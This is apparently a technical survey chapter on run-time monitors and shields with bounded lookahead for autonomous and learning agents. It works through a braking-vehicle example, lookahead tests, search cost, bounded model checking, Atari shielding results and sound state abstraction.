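# Run-time monitoring of autonomous agents with bounded lookahead

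## What a run-time monitor with bounded lookahead does

A run-time monitor is a program that observes an agent while it runs and checks whether the agent's state or next action is safe. The agent can be a robot, a car, a trained game player or software that operates a computer. A monitor with bounded lookahead checks each action before it takes effect. It predicts a limited number of steps ahead, usually with a simplified model of the agent and its surroundings, and tests whether any predicted state is unsafe. Some monitors only raise a warning. A monitor is called a shield if it also blocks or replaces the actions it classifies as unsafe.

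The obvious alternative to monitoring is to prove the agent safe before it runs. The standard automatic method is model checking, which examines every execution that a model of the system allows. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives three reasons why this often fails in practice. Checking every execution usually means generating all the system's states, and there may be far too many. The proof also covers only the model, and the real program may differ slightly from it. Finally, when behaviour depends heavily on the surroundings, there may be no precise description of them to include in the model.

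An agent that learns makes this worse. It changes as it trains and often acts at random in order to explore, so even if it happens to be safe, there is nothing fixed to verify upfront (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*). An agent can also perform well and still be unsafe. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) ran seven trained agents, built with some of the best methods of the time, on Atari video games from 30 starting positions per game. They checked 43 safety properties, from not losing a life to not letting a gun overheat. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but training rewards a good average, which an agent can achieve while still blundering occasionally in simple situations. Pranger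 and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, still count safety as a central obstacle to using such agents in the real world.

An ordinary monitor lets the agent run and reports a violation only after it has happened, which is too late to prevent it. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes this as the main limitation of the approach for robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when no sensor could yet register a fall.

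### A vehicle and a wall

The example from here on is a version of that car with specific numbers. The car drives at 20 m/s straight towards a wall. It can brake at 5 m/s², and every 0.5 s its agent decides whether to hold the speed or brake fully. The car is in an unsafe state if it touches the wall while moving.

Braking takes 5 m/s off the speed every second, so the vehicle needs 20 / 5 = 4 s to stop, which is eight decisions. Its stopping distance is v² / 2a = 400 / 10 = 40 m. If braking starts exactly 40 m from the wall, the vehicle comes to rest just as it reaches the wall, which the rule permits. If braking starts at 30 m, the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s. A crash is therefore already certain at 30 m, even though a camera would still show the vehicle upright, undamaged and on the road.

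A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the distance to the wall, d, and the speed, v. *Transition systems*, a set of RWTH Aachen lecture slides on model checking, gives as other examples the current colour of a traffic light and the values of all the variables in a program together with the place the program has reached. An *action* is what the agent can choose in a state. A *transition system* is a set of states together with the steps that lead from one to another under each action. Holding the speed for one step leads to distance d − 0.5v at the same speed. Braking leads to distance d − 0.5v + 0.625 and speed v − 2.5, because the vehicle travels 0.625 m less when it brakes for that half second. A step leads to an unsafe state if, at any moment during it, the vehicle touches the wall while moving. The agent's *policy* is its rule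 for choosing an action in each state, whether a person wrote that rule or a neural network learned it.

A *labelling function* marks every state as safe or unsafe. It is trivial to write for the vehicle, but it took real work for the Atari games. Giacobbe and Kroening could read lost lives off a counter, but to tell that a gun was overheating they had to check for pixels of particular colours in particular places on the screen. They found that labels that relied on pixels took by far the most effort and were the most prone to mistakes. Such mistakes matter because a monitor looks only for states that the function marks as unsafe, so it will miss an unlabelled danger however far ahead it looks.

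An *invariant safety property* requires that the system never enter an unsafe state. More generally, a safety property is one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast the rule that a water tank should never fall below one litre, which is an invariant, with the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The valve's current position does not show whether it closed too early. But if the state also includes a timer that starts when the valve opens, the labelling function can mark "closed, with less than three seconds on the timer" as unsafe. Adding the relevant history to the state works for safety rules in general, though it makes the state larger, so safety can be treated as the avoidance of unsafe states with little loss of generality.

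The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps the monitor looks ahead, and *bounded safety* is the property that no unsafe state occurs within those H steps. With H = 8, the vehicle's monitor looks 4 s ahead. Giacobbe and Kroening define a policy as bounded safe if, wherever a safe path of length H exists, the policy picks an action that begins one. The definition sets no requirement where no such path exists, since every action then leads to an unsafe state within H steps, so a bounded-safe policy can still crash.

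### One cycle

Suppose the vehicle is 45 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s, and the agent proposes to hold its speed. The monitor first reads the state. Sensors usually deliver more than the model needs, so their output has to be translated. Pranger and Könighofer's software does this with a function that maps what the agent observes to a state of the model and drops whatever doesn't affect safety. The section "Replacing the real system with a finite abstraction" covers how to build such a reduced model soundly.

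The monitor then predicts where the proposed action leads. Holding the speed for half a second puts the vehicle 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Even if the vehicle brakes fully at every later decision, it reaches the wall about 3.1 s after the original decision, at about 7 m/s. Every other continuation reaches the wall sooner and at a higher speed. All of this falls within the 4 s horizon, so the labelling function marks an unsafe state on every path that begins with the proposed action, and the monitor rejects it. Braking at once would stop the vehicle with 5 m to spare. If the vehicle had been 60 m away, the monitor would have let it hold its speed, since 50 m would have remained afterwards. Holding is acceptable down to a distance of 50 m, which is the stopping distance plus the 10 m that the vehicle covers in one step.

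What happens after a refusal depends on the kind of monitor. A monitor that only warns passes its verdict to a person or another program. *Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone monitor that fits a curve to the last four altitude readings, extends it two seconds ahead and raises an alarm if the predicted altitude is out of bounds. It needs no model of the drone, but its forecast can be well off when the drone manoeuvres sharply, and it doesn't account for what the drone's controller might do.

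A shield has to supply an action. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield goes through the agent's actions in the agent's order of preference and takes the first one that begins a safe path of length H. If there is none, it leaves the agent's choice unchanged. Other shields substitute a fixed action such as braking (discussed in "Dangers beyond the horizon and the use of backup plans"). Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that correct an unsafe choice after the agent makes it, and shields that give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Both kinds treat the agent as a black box. By the usual standard, given in *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield should intervene if and only if the system would otherwise be sure to violate its specification.

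The monitor has to reach its verdict quickly, because one that takes 0.6 s is useless to a vehicle that decides every 0.5 s. One remedy is to compute the verdict for every state and action beforehand and store the results in a table. The shield then looks up the verdict at run time. Pranger and Könighofer do this, and they set the horizon in that advance computation. In one of their examples, the shield blocks any action whose risk of leading to an unsafe state within 15 steps is above 5 percent. However, the table has to cover every state the system could reach. Könighofer and colleagues point out that for large environments the computation becomes very long and the table enormous, and that the table can't be computed beforehand for an environment that changes or is partly unknown.

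The alternative is to analyse only the next few steps from the agent's current state, during execution, in the time between two decisions. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a method of this type and note as its weakness that the analysis isn't guaranteed to finish in time. The method suits an agent that can stand still while it waits for an answer, which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s cannot do.

### From runtime verification to shields

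Runtime verification, named after a 2001 workshop, checks the one run in progress, whereas model checking proves properties of all runs of a system. Checking one run takes far less computation and needs no model. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace, the record of the run so far, and returns a verdict. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the property, "true" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Such a monitor detects violations but typically does not intervene in the program.

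Intervention was studied earlier in computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. By definition, they have no information about what the program might do next, and Schneider left open how much power such information would add. Schneider also points out that terminating a program cannot enforce the safety property "Nobody waits more than so many seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program stops. Vehicles present a similar problem, since a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s keeps moving after its control software is terminated.

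Later researchers devised gentler enforcers that suppress actions, insert them, or delay them until the execution proves harmless. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) observed in *Shield Synthesis* that none of these suited hardware that has to produce an output at every tick. They proposed a component, called a shield, that corrects wrong outputs immediately, only when necessary and as little as possible. In their example, a traffic light controller is too complex to verify, but a small shield can guarantee that two crossing roads never both have a green light, whatever the controller does. Alshiekh and colleagues then applied shields to learning agents, computing the shield from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment.

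The model allows a monitor to look ahead, and it changes the verdicts. For the vehicle at 30 m and 20 m/s, the trace alone gives an inconclusive verdict, because nothing in it rules out that the vehicle stops instantly. A monitor with a model of the brakes can rule that out. Ferrando and colleagues use as a test case a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear store. Its model says that after a high radiation reading it must return to the entrance and abort, so their monitor can report, before the rover aborts, that the mission will not be completed. This verdict is conditional on the model. If the rover does something the model does not allow, the monitor reports that instead and stops predicting.

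Waiting until every continuation is bad can still be too optimistic when someone else controls part of what happens next. Suppose that, instead of a wall, the vehicle has a lorry ahead of it driving at the same speed, and follows so closely that it could not avoid a collision if the lorry braked hard. The monitor gives no warning, because there is no crash in the continuations where the lorry drives on. Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability* (2011), argued that the monitor should treat the situation as a game between the system and its environment. They split the inconclusive verdict into cases where the system can still guarantee that it keeps the rule and cases where the environment can force it to break the rule. The vehicle behind the lorry is in the second case, although no collision has happened and perhaps none will.

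Könighofer and colleagues think the trace-based view is reasonable for most software, where the environment rarely behaves in the worst possible way, but that monitors based on it react too late for agents that learn. Ehlers and Finkbeiner also had their monitor check whether the environment can force the violation within a finite number of steps, to measure how urgent the danger is. A monitor with bounded lookahead sets that number in advance, to H, and checks nothing beyond it.

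## Searching the next few steps for unsafe states

The outcome of the next H steps depends on the agent's later actions and the environment's responses, neither of which is available to the monitor when it runs its check. "Safe for H steps" can therefore mean three different things, and a designer can easily describe one but implement another.

### Three tests

Let Next(s, a) be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. It has one member if the environment always responds the same way, and several if the response can vary. Each of the three tests is a condition on a state s with h steps left to examine. At h = 0, they require only that s is safe. For h > 0, they differ in how they treat the agent's next action. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "for some".

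The *all-paths test* requires that no sequence of actions can lead to an unsafe state:

All(s, h): s is safe, and ∀a ∀s′ ∈ Next(s, a): All(s′, h − 1)

The *own-plan test* follows only the agent's policy π:

Own(s, h): s is safe, and ∀s′ ∈ Next(s, π(s)): Own(s′, h − 1)

The *safe-strategy test* requires that the agent could stay safe whatever the environment does:

Can(s, h): s is safe, and ∃a ∀s′ ∈ Next(s, a): Can(s′, h − 1)

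The monitor checks a proposed action by evaluating the condition with h = H − 1 in every state the action can lead to. A state that passes the all-paths test also passes the own-plan test. A state that passes the own-plan test also passes the safe-strategy test, because the agent's plan is then a safe strategy.

In the earlier example, the vehicle drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, with H = 8 steps, or 4 s. Its policy is to brake once the wall is within 42 m. At 60 m, the all-paths test rejects holding speed because the vehicle would cover 80 m if it did so for the full 4 s. The test also rejects braking, because the vehicle could release the brakes half a second later and still hit the wall. At 55 m, the own-plan test rejects holding speed because the vehicle would hold again at 45 m, start to brake at 35 m and crash about 3.6 s after the original decision. The safe-strategy test accepts holding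 speed at 55 m because the vehicle could brake from 45 m and stop 5 m short of the wall.

The all-paths test detects every danger within the horizon, provided that the model includes everything the agent and the environment can do. It also raises false alarms, and near a hazard it may leave the agent no permitted action. It makes sense mainly where nobody can intervene during the next H steps.

If the monitor only warns, the own-plan test is right about the vehicle at 55 m, because the vehicle will crash unless somebody steps in. For a shield the verdict is premature, because the shield could still refuse the second hold at 45 m. The test misses dangers when the agent departs from its plan, for instance because it explores at random or training changes its policy in the meantime. If the policy itself picks at random among several actions, following one of them is not enough. The check in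 *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) covers every action the policy might take. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit of predictions tied to one policy, in robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It uses the term "safe dead end" for a movement that passes a check of the immediate future but leaves the robot's policy no chance of finishing its task safely, although a different controller might still manage it from the same position.

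The safe-strategy test interferes the least of the three tests. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a shield as minimally interfering if it blocks or replaces an action only when that action would make it impossible to guarantee safety. The safe-strategy test applies this rule over a bounded horizon. It relies on something keeping the agent on the safe strategy later, which a shield can do but a monitor that only warns cannot. It also assumes worst-case behaviour from the environment. A vehicle that follows a lorry too closely fails the test because the lorry might brake hard, but on most days the lorry doesn't and the alarm is false.

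One shortcut is to accept an action as soon as the search finds one safe path that begins with it. If the environment's responses are fixed, this gives the same verdicts as the safe-strategy test. In the lorry example, the shortcut accepts an action that the safe-strategy test rejects, because there is a safe path on which the lorry keeps driving.

### The search and its cost

With fixed responses, the monitor can look for a safe path by depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before it tries another. Giacobbe and Kroening built their Atari shield on a search of this kind, using the game's emulator to simulate what comes next. It can run as follows:

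1. Start in the current state with the action that the agent ranks highest.
2. Simulate one step and apply the labelling function to the new state.
3. If the new state is safe and the path is shorter than H steps, continue from there with the agent's highest-ranked action.
4. If the new state is unsafe, return to the state before it and try the next action in the ranking. If no action remains there, go back one state further.
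5. Stop when a path reaches H steps without an unsafe state, and carry out its first action. If every action in the current state has failed, no safe path exists.

The search tries every continuation of one action before moving to the next, so it returns the highest-ranked action that begins a safe path.

With n actions in every state, a search over H steps has up to n^H paths. The vehicle, with two actions and eight steps, has 256. An Atari game accepts 18 actions, so five steps allow 18⁵ = 1,889,568 paths, and searching all of them means simulating about two million steps of the game. Ten steps allow about 3.6 trillion paths. The search takes longest when nearly every path becomes unsafe only at its last step, because it cannot discard any of them early.

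If an unpredictable environment can respond to each action in m ways, the number of paths rises to as many as (nm)^H. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step on a small grid. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of each grid they used.

In practice the search rarely comes near these numbers. Giacobbe and Kroening note that unsafe states are fairly rare and that the agent's own choices are usually safe for the next H steps. Their shield therefore simulates the agent's policy first and rolls back to explore other paths only if it finds a violation. In a game with fixed responses, this amounts to running the own-plan test first and the full search only when that test fails. When the plan is safe, a check with H = 5 takes five simulated steps instead of two million. The shield also stores unsafe paths between decisions, which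 helps because successive searches overlap heavily.

A monitor can save more computation if it recognises states it has already examined. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 paths, but they end in at most 61 different cells. A method that tracks the set of reachable cells, like that of Jin and colleagues, needs to examine each cell only once per step. This works for a small grid but helps much less in a game where almost every path produces a new screen.

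Other methods do not check every possible future. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree search that limits the number of branches, the number of rounds and the path length, and concentrates on the branches that look most promising. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) deals with autonomous systems in which a separate component proposes possible futures and the monitor checks each of them. Such a component may generate thousands of candidates, each containing hundreds of states and reaching up to 30 seconds ahead. The computation needed to check them grows with the number of candidates and no longer grows explosively with the horizon, but the monitor will miss any danger that occurs in none of the candidates.

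### Handing the question to a logic solver

Bounded model checking replaces the enumeration of paths with a single logical formula. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, survey the technique, which was then four years old and already in use at chip manufacturers. To find out whether a system can reach an unsafe state within k steps, they write

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Unsafe(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Unsafe(sₖ))

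where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Start describes the initial state, and Step(s, s′) is true if the system can go from s to s′ in one step. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values of the variables that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they spell out a path to an unsafe state. If none exist, no path of up to k steps leads to one.

Biere and colleagues give an example in which two programs share a resource and must never use it at the same time. One bit per program records whether it is using the resource, so the unsafe state is 11. The correct system never reaches it from 00. They then add a faulty step from 10 to 11, and with k = 2 the formula has a solution, the path 00, 10, 11.

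The formula contains one copy of Step for each step of the horizon, so its length grows in proportion to k, while the number of paths grows exponentially. Solving the formula can still take exponential time. In 2003, Biere and colleagues found that the method outperformed its main rival up to bounds of typically 60 to 80 steps, depending on the model and the solver. These bounds are far beyond the five steps of the Atari search, but a solver needs the system's rules as a formula. The Atari emulator runs the games without providing their rules in that form, so Giacobbe and Kroening used simulation instead.

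The formula as written tests all paths: the system passes if no solution exists. Replacing the last bracket with the requirement that every state from s₀ to sₖ be safe turns it into a search for a safe path. With the vehicle at 45 m, k = 8 and the first action set to holding speed, this version has no solution, so the monitor refuses the action. At 60 m it has several solutions, including holding once and then braking seven times. The safe-strategy test for an unpredictable environment is harder to express because it requires a first action that leaves a suitable second action for every response from the environment, and so on for each later step. Formulas that alternate "for some" and "for every" in this way are hard to solve for realistic models, as Biere and colleagues point out in connection with a different problem.

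To prove that a system will never violate an invariant, it is enough to look as many steps ahead as the system needs to reach any of its reachable states. Biere and colleagues call this number the completeness threshold. Computing it exactly requires alternating quantifiers, but an ordinary solver can find an upper bound, which is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. This bound can be far larger than the threshold.

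Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, put bounded model checking inside a run-time monitor. Their solver handles numbers, so the state can include quantities such as temperature. After each observation, the monitor searches for a continuation that satisfies the property and for one that violates it. If both searches succeed, the verdict stays inconclusive. If every continuation that fits the model and the observations violates the property, the monitor reports a violation.

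One example is a water heater that must bring a tank to 100 degrees within seven steps of being switched on. In the model, the temperature rises by at most 20 degrees per step. If it is still below 40 after four steps, the remaining three can add at most 60 degrees, so the monitor reports the failure three steps before the deadline.

After each new observation, the monitor can resume its search at the depth where it last stopped, because the observation only adds constraints, and adding constraints can't make an unsolvable formula solvable. This version was about ten times as fast as the next-best one on traces of medium length. A bounded search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a continuation further on, so the monitor then calls a slower, complete model checker. If the bounded search finds every continuation that exists, the monitor calls the model checker at most twice in a run.

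Speed remains a limitation. For the water heater, checking two properties over just three observations took 0.9 s on a laptop with a search bound of 50, and 0.6 s with a bound of 30. Either delay would be too long for the vehicle. Cimatti and colleagues have slower systems in mind, such as planetary explorers that make observations infrequently.

Solvers are also an alternative to automata, which are more established for this task. Ferrando and colleagues translate their rover's design model into an automaton that restricts which futures the monitor considers. Constructing such automata can take a great deal of computation. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite the property after each observation and use a solver to check whether any finite continuation could still satisfy it. They report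 a good trade-off for properties that involve no arithmetic. Their monitor considers continuations of any finite length, so it needs no horizon.

### Bounded prescience on Atari games

In 2021, Giacobbe and Kroening ran the best-documented test of the plain search, which they call bounded-prescience shielding. Before adding the shield, they analysed 301 pairings of an agent with a property, and the agent satisfied the property from every starting state in only 72 of them. An agent usually satisfied a property in all 30 runs or in none.

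Researchers expected a short search to help with what they call shallow properties. A property is shallow if recent actions always cause its violations, meaning that any unsafe state could still have been avoided at some point in the ten frames before it. Examples are not overheating the gun in the game Assault, where holding fire is a safe choice right up to the last frame, and not stepping off the court in Double Dunk. Every agent violated one of the shallow properties, although these rules look easy to follow.

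The researchers tested a shield with a horizon of H = 5 on two agents, DQN and IQN, named after their training methods. With the shield, both agents satisfied the shallow properties completely, without further training. The shield also corrected violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. Average scores rose only marginally. The researchers think this may help explain why ordinary training doesn't remove the violations, since an agent gains little reward by avoiding them.

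For most of the other properties the shield changed nothing. With DQN, 26 of the 43 properties held in 0% of the runs both with and without it, and with IQN the same was true of 21. Bowling shows how this happens. One property forbids missing all the pins, and by the time the ball misses, the throw that caused the miss lies hundreds of frames in the past. At the moment of the throw, every path of five steps looks safe, so the shield lets any throw pass. When the miss finally comes within the horizon, no safe path is left and the shield returns control to the original policy. Looking even 100 steps ahead with 18 actions would mean up to 18¹⁰⁰ paths, a number with 126 digits. (Unavoidable dangers past the horizon are the subject of "Dangers beyond the horizon and the use of backup plans".)

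Giacobbe and Kroening describe their shield in two conflicting ways. In the introduction, the shield chooses the agent's preferred action among those "whose traces are all labelled as safe", which is the all-paths test. The formal definition requires only that an action begin one safe path of length H. An Atari game's responses are fixed once it has started, so this is equivalent to the safe-strategy test. The difference matters in Assault when one more shot would overheat the gun. The shield in the formal definition blocks only firing, while the one in the introduction would also have to block holding fire, because the agent could fire one frame later, unless the gun cooled down in between.

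One safe path would also stop being equivalent to a safe strategy if the games used "sticky actions", a common way of making Atari games less predictable. The software that runs the games then sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one, often with a probability of 25%. A path may then be safe only if the software executes every chosen action. The experiments avoided this by varying only the start of each game.

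*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the method's computational overhead as substantial even at H = 5. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) notes that the method needs a simulator while the agent runs, which is difficult if the simulator requires a lot of computation. Both papers build on the method but look ahead in a learned model instead.

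### Predictive shields since 2025

Recent shields tend to use lookahead to do more than accept or reject a plan. Jin and colleagues designed one for an agent trained with Dyna-Q, a method in which the agent learns a table of each action's value in each state and also practises on a model of its environment. The shield runs the own-plan test N steps ahead. If the plan passes, the agent carries it out. If it fails, the shield makes a temporary copy of the table for the nearby states and updates it by simulating what would happen there with the shield active. The agent then picks an action from the updated table. Because a failed test leads to a new plan, the premature rejections typical of the own-plan test do little harm. The safety guarantee comes from a separate safety controller, which the researchers assume is given, so it doesn't depend on N. This controller replaces any action that would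 take the agent outside the states where the controller can keep it safe.

The tests of the predictive shield used grids of 36 or 49 cells that had changed since training. In one grid, new obstacles blocked the agent's learned route. Without a shield, the agent drove into them. With a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves by stopping, it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With the predictive shield at N = 0, the agent circled. At N = 1 it found a new route that was on average 6.2% longer than the best one across the various starting cells, and each step took 1.15 s to compute. At N = 2 the excess fell to 4.6%, but each step took 1.76 s. In a second grid, where a closed gate opened at the third time step, the simple shield did best because waiting at the gate happened to be the right move.

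The method of Nguyen and colleagues also does extra checking only when something seems wrong. If the robot's proposed movement sets off an alarm, the method compares it with a few alternatives. Like the Atari shield, it starts with the preferred action, but the Atari shield simulates that action, whereas this method lets through a movement that leads to a dead end if it doesn't set off the alarm. The basic version doesn't simulate the future. When the researchers added a small number of simulated continuations in one of their test settings, the robot completed more tasks safely and the safety cost fell further.

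A longer horizon isn't always better if the prediction is learned. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) replace the search with a neural network trained to estimate whether a four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. In simulation, longer horizons worked better against failures that develop over several steps, but they made the network harder to train and could make it overcautious in unfamiliar conditions.

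The horizon a task needs can be hard to guess. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied it from 6 to 200 steps. Their shield normally allows an action if the agent could then get through the horizon with a risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows only those within one percentage point of the safest, whereas the Atari shield would hand control back to the policy. In one test environment, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows its choice for 100 steps. With every horizon up to 75, it learned to take the more rewarding but riskier road, and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, but none were with horizons of 100 or more. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, longer horizons gradually reduced the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to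 1.5%, but also reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. Such long horizons are feasible because the environments have only 202 to 2,000 states, so the risk can be computed state by state instead of path by path.

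## Replacing the real system with a finite abstraction

The searches in the previous section need either a small model or an exact simulator, and most agents have neither. The vehicle's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, and even a digital system can have too many states to list. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, verified a processor circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. Nobody has an exact simulator of a public road. A monitor therefore usually searches an abstraction, a smaller model in which each abstract state stands for many real ones. The difficulty is making sure that what holds in the abstraction also holds in the real system.

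### Merging states

An *abstraction map* α assigns every real state s to an abstract state α(s). The rule for the steps of the smaller model goes back to Clarke and colleagues. With actions added, it is that an abstract state A leads to an abstract state B under action a if any real state in A can step into B:

A →ᵃ B if there are real states s and s′ with α(s) = A, α(s′) = B and s′ ∈ Next(s, a)

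An abstract state counts as unsafe if any real state in it is unsafe.

Designers often build the map by *predicate abstraction*, which Graf and Saidi introduced in 1997 in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*. The designer chooses a few statements about the state, called predicates, and merges all real states in which the same predicates are true. With l predicates there are at most 2^l abstract states, and fewer if some combinations are impossible. Graf and Saidi's tool finds the steps between abstract states with an automatic theorem prover. For each predicate, the prover tries to show that it must be true after the step, and then that it must be false. If both attempts fail, the tool allows both outcomes. The tool reduced a communication protocol, whose lists of sent and received messages can grow without limit, to five abstract states in 68 seconds.

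The same idea works for software agents. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces an agent's whole transcript with the truth values of predicates such as "holds write capability" and "an irreversible call has executed". It also groups the agent's actions into types. If an action's effect depends on something its type leaves out, the abstract state has to include that information.

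For the vehicle, take two predicates, "near" (within 40 m of the wall) and "moving". The unsafe states get an abstract state of their own, "crash". Otherwise they would share a state with every slow vehicle near the wall, and that whole state would count as unsafe. Since the vehicle covers at most 10 m per step, the rule gives these steps:

| Abstract state | Holding speed can lead to | Braking can lead to |
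|---|---|---|
| Far, moving | far, moving; near, moving | far, moving; near, moving; far, stopped; near, stopped |
| Near, moving | near, moving; crash | near, moving; near, stopped; crash |
| Far, stopped | far, stopped | far, stopped |
| Near, stopped | near, stopped | near, stopped |

### What the abstraction guarantees

Suppose the monitor searches this model from α(s₀), the abstract version of the current state, and finds no path of up to H steps to an unsafe abstract state. Then no real path of up to H steps from s₀ reaches an unsafe state. This is because the rule adds an abstract step from α(sᵢ) to α(sᵢ₊₁) for every real step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. Any real path s₀, s₁, …, sₖ with k ≤ H therefore has a matching abstract path α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(sₖ). If sₖ were unsafe, α(sₖ) would be unsafe too, and the search would have found it.

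The proof requires every real step to have an abstract counterpart. It still holds if the abstraction has extra steps that no real system takes. Computing exactly the steps that the rule requires can take too much computation, so Clarke and colleagues derive a somewhat larger set directly from the program's text. Graf and Saidi's tool also includes extra steps when its prover is too weak to find a proof. Such an over-approximation can cause false alarms, but it can't make the monitor miss a danger within the horizon if the monitor uses the all-paths test.

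The abstraction can cause false alarms even when a vehicle has ample room to stop. A vehicle 39 m from the wall at 2 m/s needs only 2² / 10 = 0.4 m to stop. But the abstraction puts it in the same state, "near, moving", as a vehicle 5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which will crash within half a second whatever it does. Both actions can therefore lead to "crash" from that state, and the monitor flags the slow vehicle with a single step of lookahead.

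With two steps of lookahead, the monitor flags every moving vehicle, even one a kilometre away, because the abstraction contains the path from "far, moving" to "near, moving" to "crash". A vehicle at 45 m can take the first step and a vehicle at 5 m can take the second, but no vehicle can take both in succession. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call such a path *spurious* in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Looking further ahead makes the problem worse, because at each additional step the path can continue from a different real state than the one it had reached.

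### Why one safe path proves nothing

A shield that accepts an action as soon as it finds one safe path can instead miss a real danger. The vehicle at 30 m and 20 m/s is certain to crash. In the abstraction it is "near, moving", and braking can lead from there to "near, stopped", where the vehicle stays safe forever. That step is in the table only because slower vehicles can take it, but the search still finds a safe abstract path and the shield reports no danger.

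Spurious paths thus cause false alarms in a search for danger and missed dangers in a search for safety. Clarke and colleagues give a simpler example, a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the abstraction merges "green" and "yellow" into a single state "go", then "go" can lead to itself, and the abstract light can stay there indefinitely. A search for an endless path without red would find one, although the real light has none.

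Both the 1994 definition and Graf and Saidi's method therefore carry over only properties that concern all paths. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) showed that the abstraction frameworks of its time were inherently incomplete for properties that require some path to exist. The Atari shield can rely on one safe path because its emulator runs the actual game, so every path it finds is real.

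The repair is to run the safe-strategy test on the abstraction, with "some action" followed by "all possible successors":

Can*(A, h): A is safe, and ∃a ∀B with A →ᵃ B: Can*(B, h − 1)

If α(s) passes for h steps, then the real state s passes the original test Can(s, h). This holds for h = 0 because both tests require only a safe state. For a larger h, let a be the action that the abstract test found. Every real successor s′ of s under a belongs to an abstract successor of α(s) that passes for h − 1 steps. By induction, s′ passes Can(s′, h − 1), so s passes Can(s, h). The vehicle at 30 m now fails, because braking from "near, moving" can also lead to "crash".

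The argument assumes that the agent can take action a in every real state that the abstract state covers. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) made this an explicit condition in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, along with the condition that the abstraction covers all successors. An older, widely used relation between systems and abstractions lets the real action differ from the abstract one and depend on the exact real state. Suppose an abstract state merges "obstacle on the left" with "obstacle on the right", and the abstract plan is to swerve. The correct direction depends on information that the abstraction has discarded, so a controller that receives only the abstract state can't carry out the plan.

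Reissig and colleagues proved that under their two conditions, any controller designed for the abstraction works on the real system using only the abstract state as input. They also proved the converse, that if every such controller carries over in this way, the two conditions must hold. For safety, *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives a formula in which the real controller permits in each state what the abstract controller permits in the corresponding abstract state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies this arrangement to agents that learn, with a shield that observes only α(s) even though the real system may have infinitely many states.

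### A better predicate

The repaired test no longer misses the danger at 30 m, but with the predicates "near" and "moving" it still flags the vehicle at 39 m and 2 m/s. The abstraction has to separate vehicles that can stop before the wall from those that can't, which the predicate "can still stop" does. It is true if the stopping distance, v² / 10, is at most the distance to the wall, d.

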